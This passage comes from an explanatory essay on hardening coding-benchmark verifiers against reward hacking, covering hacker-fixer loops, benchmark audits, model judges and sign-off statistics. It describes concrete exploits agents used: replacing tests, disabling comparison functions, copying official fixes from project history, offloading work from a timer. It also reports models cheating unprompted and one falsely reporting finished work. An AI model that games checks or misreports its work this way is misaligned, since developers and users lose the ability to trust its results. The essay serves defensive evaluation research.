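Better attackers probably don't explain the increase in hackable tasks, because the June and October papers report the same three models, the same 4,848 passing runs and the same 3,632 hacks among them. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest collection, whose tasks were generated automatically. The whole increase is in the other four collections, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Duplicates can't account for this rise, because the April count for those four collections was only 107 with duplicates included.

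Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the change. They may have matched runs to tasks differently or used a looser rule for calling a task hackable, but this is a guess. Until someone explains the change, neither 15% nor 53% is a reliable estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re separately audited the same 89 tasks for defects of every kind, including flawed instructions and software that had changed since release. They found problems in 28 tasks and fixed them in version 2.1. Scores then rose by up to 12 points, so some of the defects had evidently been causing honest agents to fail.

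### Separating the grader before the loop

Zeng and colleagues deal with the shared container first. Their system runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the task and records which files the solution changes. It uses these files to list the outputs to pass to the separate grading container. This first list is deliberately broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

The hacker-fixer loop comes next, with stricter checks on each repair. A reviewing model rejects any repair that weakens a real check or changes what the task requires. Every known honest solution in a stored collection must pass again, and a new solver that has not seen the reference or the verifier must also complete the task.

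The new solver can catch mistakes that the stored solutions miss. On a task to build an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair, but the new solver's program failed because it needed a file that the repair had removed from the list of outputs. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the rest of its repair.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. The researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the starting rates below are not typical of the benchmark. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 then succeeded, with three attempts per task in each condition.

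| What Claude Opus 5 tried | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheat without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat while able to read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation provided most of the protection against known exploits. Without it, they still succeeded 82.0% of the time after the same loop, which supports the view that the shared container had limited the earlier results on Terminal Bench. After separation, the descriptions even made attacks less successful, presumably because they led the model to try methods that no longer worked.

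Separation did little against an attacker who could read the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the test attackers, did slightly better with that access after separation (89.9%) than before (82.4%). An attacker who knows exactly what the tests check can often submit an output that passes them, wherever the tests run.

The loop did less well on 155 tasks from SETA. Claude Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1% to 62.8% after separation and to 35.1% after the loop. Its honest solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. A team could accept that loss more easily in training, where it has many other tasks, than at a merge gate.

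### Why repeated repair beat a single round

The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task, then having the fixer address them all in a single repair.

| Method | Honest solving | Cheating without help | Cheating while able to read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with checks on it | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
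| Repeated attack and repair, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Fifteen attacks on the same verifier may all use the easiest exploit. Once the fixer blocks that exploit, the hacker has to find another, which may target the repair itself.

This happened on a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The separated grader still accepted the agent's copies of the tests, so the hacker replaced them. The fixer supplied protected tests, but the hacker disabled the function they used to compare results. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker interfered with that too. In later attacks, the hacker stored the answers or skipped tests, and the fixer made another repair each time. In the single-repair version, the tests still relied on the comparison function that the hacker could disable. With access to the verifier, Claude Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts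 and the repeatedly repaired version in none.

The full loop cost about $153 in recorded model fees, compared with $25 for the single-repair experiments, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending. The loop still cost only about $1.45 per task, excluding some of the calls for judging and reviewing.

Checking repairs makes the defense slightly less secure. Without any of the three checks, the loop cut the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier to 57.5%, but honest solving fell to 71.2%. Most of the drop in honest solving came in the first two rounds.

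### How a weaker model can defend against a stronger one

Developers have to build a verifier with today's models, but later models may attack it. In both papers, the attackers used for testing were stronger than the model that ran the loop. Zeng and colleagues call this weak-to-strong hardening.

A weaker model can find weaknesses in the verifier because, unlike the later attacker, it can read the verifier, try many times, and see why each attempt failed. Repairing a weakness it finds can also stop a stronger model that would have found the same weakness without these advantages.

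Letting the loop's hacker read the verifier seems to matter most. After separation, Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating without help was 30.1%. The loop lowered it to 12.1% when the hacker could read the verifier, but only to 25.8% when it couldn't. In the first paper, a similar restriction seems to have made the verifiers easier to exploit. After filtering out honest solutions, Zhong and colleagues found that known exploits worked 50.7% of the time on verifiers repaired by such a loop, up from 42.9% on the originals. They suggest that the repairs added new code for the exploits to use while leaving the original weakness open.

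The method can't protect against a kind of attack that the weaker model never finds. Zhong and colleagues found that their repairs worked much better against attacks that models invented than against those that people had discovered.

### When the attacker can read the verifier

Claude Opus 5's 63.1% success rate shows that much of the protection depends on keeping the verifier secret. The contrast was even larger on 53 KernelBench tasks, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81.1% of attempts after the loop when it could read the verifier, and on none without access to it. The first paper's 0% on KernelBench applies only to attackers without that access.

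An agent working on an ordinary project can usually read and run the tests, so a determined attacker there could achieve a success rate closer to 63.1% than to 12.1%. The lower figure is more relevant to training or benchmarks whose verifier stays hidden. Both figures are for a model that was told to cheat.

The remaining successful attacks are concentrated in certain tasks. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of tasks, compared with the roughly 95% expected if every attempt had an independent 63.1% chance of success. On the tasks where any attack succeeded, about 88% of attempts did. The loop therefore seems to have secured some tasks fairly well and left others almost as vulnerable as before. A team could attack each task several times after the loop and remove those that are still exploitable.

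More rounds might help a little. The success rate with access to the verifier was 72.9% after five rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15, so it was still falling slowly. Without that access, it barely changed after the fifth round.

The loop stops and labels a task "robust" when its hacker fails three times in a row, but this shows only that one weak model found no exploit in those attempts. On one KernelBench task with that label, Claude Opus 5 found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

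### Reliance on model judges

Alternating attack and repair requires a way to tell successful attacks from honest solutions. In the first loop, the fixer can judge an attack to be an honest solution, and three such judgments in a row end the loop with the task marked robust. A lenient fixer could therefore end the loop too early. In the follow-up's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which passing attacks counted, including its own.

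Researchers checked the first 49 tasks that the audit's judge had called hackable and found no mistakes. If those tasks had been a random sample, this would put the rate of false alarms below about 6% with 95% confidence, but they weren't chosen at random. The check also couldn't reveal hacks that the judge had missed.

The main finding doesn't depend on the judge. In the first paper's Terminal Bench results, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7% when every passing attack counted, and from 31.5% to 12.7% when only attacks judged to be hacks counted. The loop also has a solver run each repaired task, so it relies less on opinion than the judges who misread generated tests in Rajan's experiment.

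Judges can do much worse on new cases than on familiar ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) describes a judge that called a task's instructions insufficient because a test assumed a person was shorter than three metres. Bercovich, who worked on both hacker-fixer papers, thinks a human still has to read the record of what the agent did. Bercovich also advises rerunning the normal solution after any repair, because a fixer can make the task impossible.

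Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was creating training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April it stopped changing the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

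### Repair before and during training

Developers have begun to use parts of this method. Terminal-Bench now runs a cheating agent when reviewing new tasks, and version 3.0 grades in a separate container. The developers of the language model MiMo-V2.6 had a "hack agent" attack their training environments, fixed what it found and ran it again. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), these checks kept exposing more weaknesses, and the developers continued until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

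An attacker that finds no exploit before training starts may still miss ones the model learns later. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes repairing environments while the model trains. When a detector flags a passing solution, the model keeps its reward for that attempt, so it gains nothing from hiding what it did, and a second model repairs the verifier for later attempts. The repair must leave the task unchanged, make the exploit fail, and let known good solutions pass.

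In an experiment with a small model, repair cut cheating across the whole of training from 36.9% of attempts to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Withholding the reward for flagged solutions instead cut cheating to 0.14%, so most of the fall probably came from having a good detector. Repair had a clearer advantage in learning, since withholding the reward raised the share of new tasks solved only to 38.3%. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had built the training environments around eight known groups of weaknesses and the detector looked for evidence of these kinds of cheating.

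Lu and colleagues argue that a false alarm does no harm. If the detector flags an honest solution, a repair would have to reject it while accepting the reference solution, which should be impossible if both meet the requirements. This assumes that the repaired tests treat all correct solutions alike, which the unfair rounding test in the billing example does not do.

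## Deciding whether the suite is good enough

Somebody has to decide whether the suite is good enough to accept changes. The suite can accept wrong work, as the original billing tests accept the flat fee of 4, or reject correct work, as the unfair rounding test does.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes. The current suite passes 20% of the wrong ones and fails 2% of the correct ones. A stricter suite passes 10% of the wrong ones but fails 12% of the correct ones.

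| Correct changes among the 1,000 | Wrong changes merged, current suite | Wrong changes merged, stricter suite | Correct changes rejected, current suite | Correct changes rejected, stricter suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 96 |
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

When 800 of the changes are correct, the stricter suite blocks 20 more wrong changes but also rejects 80 more correct ones, so it is worth adopting only if a wrong merge does more than four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. When 500 are correct, a wrong merge only has to do more harm than a wrong rejection. A suite that is too strict for a good agent can therefore be about right for one that makes more mistakes.

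A wrong rejection can also do more harm than delaying a correct change. The agent may revise a correct solution until it passes the test, and in Vaid's experiments, a test that every correct solution failed led some agents to cheat. In training, the model loses reward when its correct solution is rejected.

Stricter tests wrongly reject correct work only if they check for something the requirement doesn't specify. Every program that meets the billing requirement passes the extra test at exactly 100. The rounding test can reject a correct program, but it would become fair if the shop wrote a rounding rule into the requirement.

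### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) breaks down the 59.4% of audited tasks that had serious flaws. OpenAI had chosen the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. As shares of the 138 tasks:

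- 35.5% had "narrow" tests, which require a particular implementation;
- 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check behaviour the description doesn't mention;
- 5.1% had other problems.

Narrow and wide tests both reject correct work. In one task, narrow tests called a new function by a name that the description never gave. In another, wide tests covered all three problems that the original change had fixed, but the description mentioned only one.

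The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The audit is also a poor guide to how often tests accept incorrect solutions, because OpenAI left out tasks that o3 passed every time, including any it passed only because the tests were weak.

Passing an unfair test can be a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

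OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the withdrawal. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then investigated under a researcher's supervision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

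This audit also counted tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem on 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it on 4.1%. The detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so both figures may be too low.

### What a sign-off should state

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs. Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints on one partly repaired version of the KernelBench verifier, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 2%. On a version repaired by a more limited loop, Gemini succeeded in 20% and Opus in 61%. Testing with either model alone would have made one of these versions look much safer than it was.

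The table lists what a sign-off should contain, based on how these researchers report their results. The figures are invented.

| What to state | Example for the billing suite |
|---|---|
| Versions | Suite 12, with the current requirements and fixed library versions |
| Attackers | Two models from different developers, told to pass without doing the work |
| Attempts | 150 by each model in each condition |
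| Success without sight of the tests | 0 of 300 |
| Success with sight of the tests | 21 of 300, all with stored answers |
| How wrong passes were confirmed | Each failed a new test that the reference solution passes |
| Honest solutions that passed | 194 of 200; the other 6 rounded differently |

This suite is probably good enough for training with hidden tests. It is weaker as a merge gate, where agents can usually read the tests and 7% of attacks would succeed. The six rejected solutions also suggest that the shop needs to decide how to round.

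The number of attempts matters most when none succeed. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. A sign-off should give the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded. After Zhong and colleagues hardened Terminal Bench, 16.7% of attacks without hints succeeded, but with three attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 30.3% of tasks.

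A fall in the honest pass rate can mean that the suite now rejects correct work, or that it no longer accepts wrong work from honest attempts. Buchanan and colleagues found that some of their repairs to Terminal-Bench lowered pass rates because the old tests were too lenient. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the newly rejected solutions to tell which has happened.

The statement should also include the time limit. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one set of agent tools than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when it had much more time with each set.

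### Why a sign-off expires

A stronger model can find a weakness that earlier ones missed, so an old audit may be weak evidence about a new agent. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Model judges read each run and counted a violation only if they found evidence that the agent cheated in a specific way, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. Two of the researchers agreed on 31 of a sample of 39 runs, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

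The table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation. The comparisons use tasks that all the compared models passed, except that each of the newest models has a smaller set.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24.5% | Fable 5: 73.5% | Fable 5.1: 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 1.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

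In most violations, the model found the official fix in the project's history. The later models mostly cheated on new tasks. Of the two Anthropic models, Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse was true of one task.

Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall in the last column to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the project's history or the internet. But the fall shows that the newest model isn't always the best attacker. An audit using only GPT-6 Astra would have found no violations on a benchmark where its predecessor cheated on two-thirds of the tasks. A repeat audit should therefore include older models and known exploits as well as the new model.

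Replaying an old exploit is not enough to check a repair. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair blocked the path an agent had used to reach protected material but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The old exploit no longer worked, so the repair seemed successful until one of seven fresh attempts found the copy. After the copy was removed, two models each made at most four more attempts, and none reached the protected material. This was a short test, though, and even eight attempts would all fail 29% of the time if each still had a one-in-seven chance of success.

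Suites can also become outdated even if no new model is introduced. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 12 had broken because a library, website or other outside dependency had changed. Rerunning the reference solution on a schedule is an easy way to catch this kind of fault.

### What upkeep costs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest repairs so far. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. In the last of three repair rounds, automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours deciding what to do about them. That is about two hours per flagged task, or ten weeks' work for one engineer. The total effort was larger, because a final review edited another 340 tasks.

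The engineers usually corrected the instructions rather than the hidden tests, to avoid changing what the benchmark measured. For each correction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new instructions. The correction was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks whether the tests reject correct work, although one solution can't represent every valid approach.

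The paper's categories of defect can be grouped by the error they cause.

| Effect of the main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work could fail | 357 | 46 |
| The task was too easy, or wrong work could pass | 19 | 37 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers spent most of their effort on letting correct work pass. They wrote no new tests, so they had to remove nearly every task whose tests they judged too weak. This may help explain why Rajan could still hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks after the repair. The best agent now passes 99.4% of the tasks, which is good evidence that few of them reject correct work but little evidence of how many accept wrong work.

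Buchanan and colleagues tried to make upkeep continuous. Their agents collect reports and past runs, rerun the reference solution and propose repairs, which only human maintainers can accept. Judging by the precision and recall they report, the agents flagged 35 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. The agents had also helped to choose the repairs, so their true accuracy may be lower. That is good enough for deciding what a person should read first, but not for changing a gate automatically.

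After the repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, which accounted for about 63% of the change across the repaired tasks. But the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new scores. A team that uses a benchmark only to choose an agent can therefore tolerate many faults that would be unacceptable in a suite that decides whether to accept an agent's changes.

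### Whether tests can be the only gate

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no single signal can be enough for training coding agents. It judges a signal by three qualities:

- scalability, meaning that it is cheap enough to use on every attempt;
- faithfulness, meaning that it reflects what the user wanted;
- robustness, meaning that it still works when a model optimises against it.

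Tests scale and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what people want. Model judges scale and cover more, but the model being judged can learn to exploit them. Expert review reflects what people want and is robust, but it doesn't scale. People can't specify everything they want in advance, and training pushes a model towards whatever the signal leaves out. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed signal will keep working as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

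It tested this view on four kinds of work. For bug fixing, the developers trained a model with tests as the reward. They then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the official fix. The figures are averages over three benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
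| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Training with the monitor lowered the total pass rate, so anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. But the researchers used the same monitor to train the model and to count its shortcuts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from shortcuts that the monitor missed, although the developers reviewed new attempts and updated the monitor during training.

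A judge that scored websites from their code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code. This didn't happen with a judge that clicked through the working page. The screenshot judge's rankings of eight models correlated with people's rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. Agreement on individual pages matters more for a gate, which has to judge individual pieces of work.

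The third experiment used engineers' replies to a coding assistant as the training signal. A model trained this way scored 28.1% on an internal bug-fixing benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations. In the last experiment, an AI agent evaluated whole programs. It picked the best of up to four candidates 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after the researchers improved its instructions, but adding more rules lowered this to 59.6%. The agent sometimes fixed the code before grading it or excused test failures.

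In that experiment, the "best" program was the one that did best on the original project's tests, so the Qwen Team still needed a test suite to find out whether its evaluator worked. This is a large part of the case for tests. They are the one check that can run on every change and that anyone can rerun with the same result. A failing test also identifies an input to investigate. Agents' own reports can't replace tests. Jarmak describes a model that submitted finished work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

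Tests also preserve what other checks discover. If a reviewer or user finds a fault, the team can write a test for it so that nobody has to find it again. Dan and colleagues suggest a similar use for their repaired benchmark, saying that when a product fails a task that every recent system solves, its developers should find out why. These advantages depend on upkeep, since a test whose dependencies have changed no longer gives the same result.

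The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen Team keeps the tests and adds to them, and anyone who relies on tests needs another way to find out what they miss. Tests alone seem a reasonable gate for a change with a narrow, written requirement whose faults are easy to undo, such as a new layout for an internal report. They are a poor sole gate for login code, and they are risky as the only signal in long training runs, where the model has thousands of chances to find a gap and nobody reads most of its work.

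### Human review, staged release and formal specification

A human reviewer can notice that a requirement is wrong, or that a change does something nobody thought to forbid. But even careful reviewers miss faults. Three experts independently reviewed every SWE-bench Verified task, and OpenAI later found that many of the tasks were flawed. Jarmak points out that in large organisations review time was scarce even before agents began submitting changes, and that no reviewer sees the whole system.

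Review can also fail to stop a bad change even when the reviewer is right. Jarmak warns that some systems record a rejection but still let the change proceed, so a team should test that a rejection blocks it. Jarmak also recommends expanding agents' authority one type of action at a time. Success with documentation, for example, is not evidence that an agent can safely change payment code without approval.

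Staged release means giving a change to a small share of users, watching for problems, and then extending or withdrawing it. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once on the first day. Real traffic also includes conditions that tests often leave out, such as the overlapping requests that exposed one vinext visitor's session to another.

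Staged release only helps if somebody notices the fault. In the Qwen Team's conversations, 76.6% of engineers' replies after the opening request were neutral, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the work is correct. It is also poor protection against an attacker, who can wait until everyone has the new version before acting. And withdrawing a change doesn't recover private data that has leaked.

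A formal specification states the required behaviour in mathematical language, so that a program called a proof checker can verify a proof that the code meets it. Tests show that the code matches the specification for the inputs tried, while a proof shows that it does for every valid input. The billing function's specification takes one line, and neither the version with the flat fee nor the one with the misplaced threshold could satisfy it.

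A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If the shop's specification doesn't mention rounding, the proof won't reveal the omission. Writing a full specification for software as large as a web framework would take a lot of work, and one based on the Next.js documentation would have left out the caching precaution that vinext lacked. The proof checker also needs the same protection as any other verifier. On one Terminal-Bench 4.1 task, Rajan's attacking model got a proof accepted by disabling part of the check.
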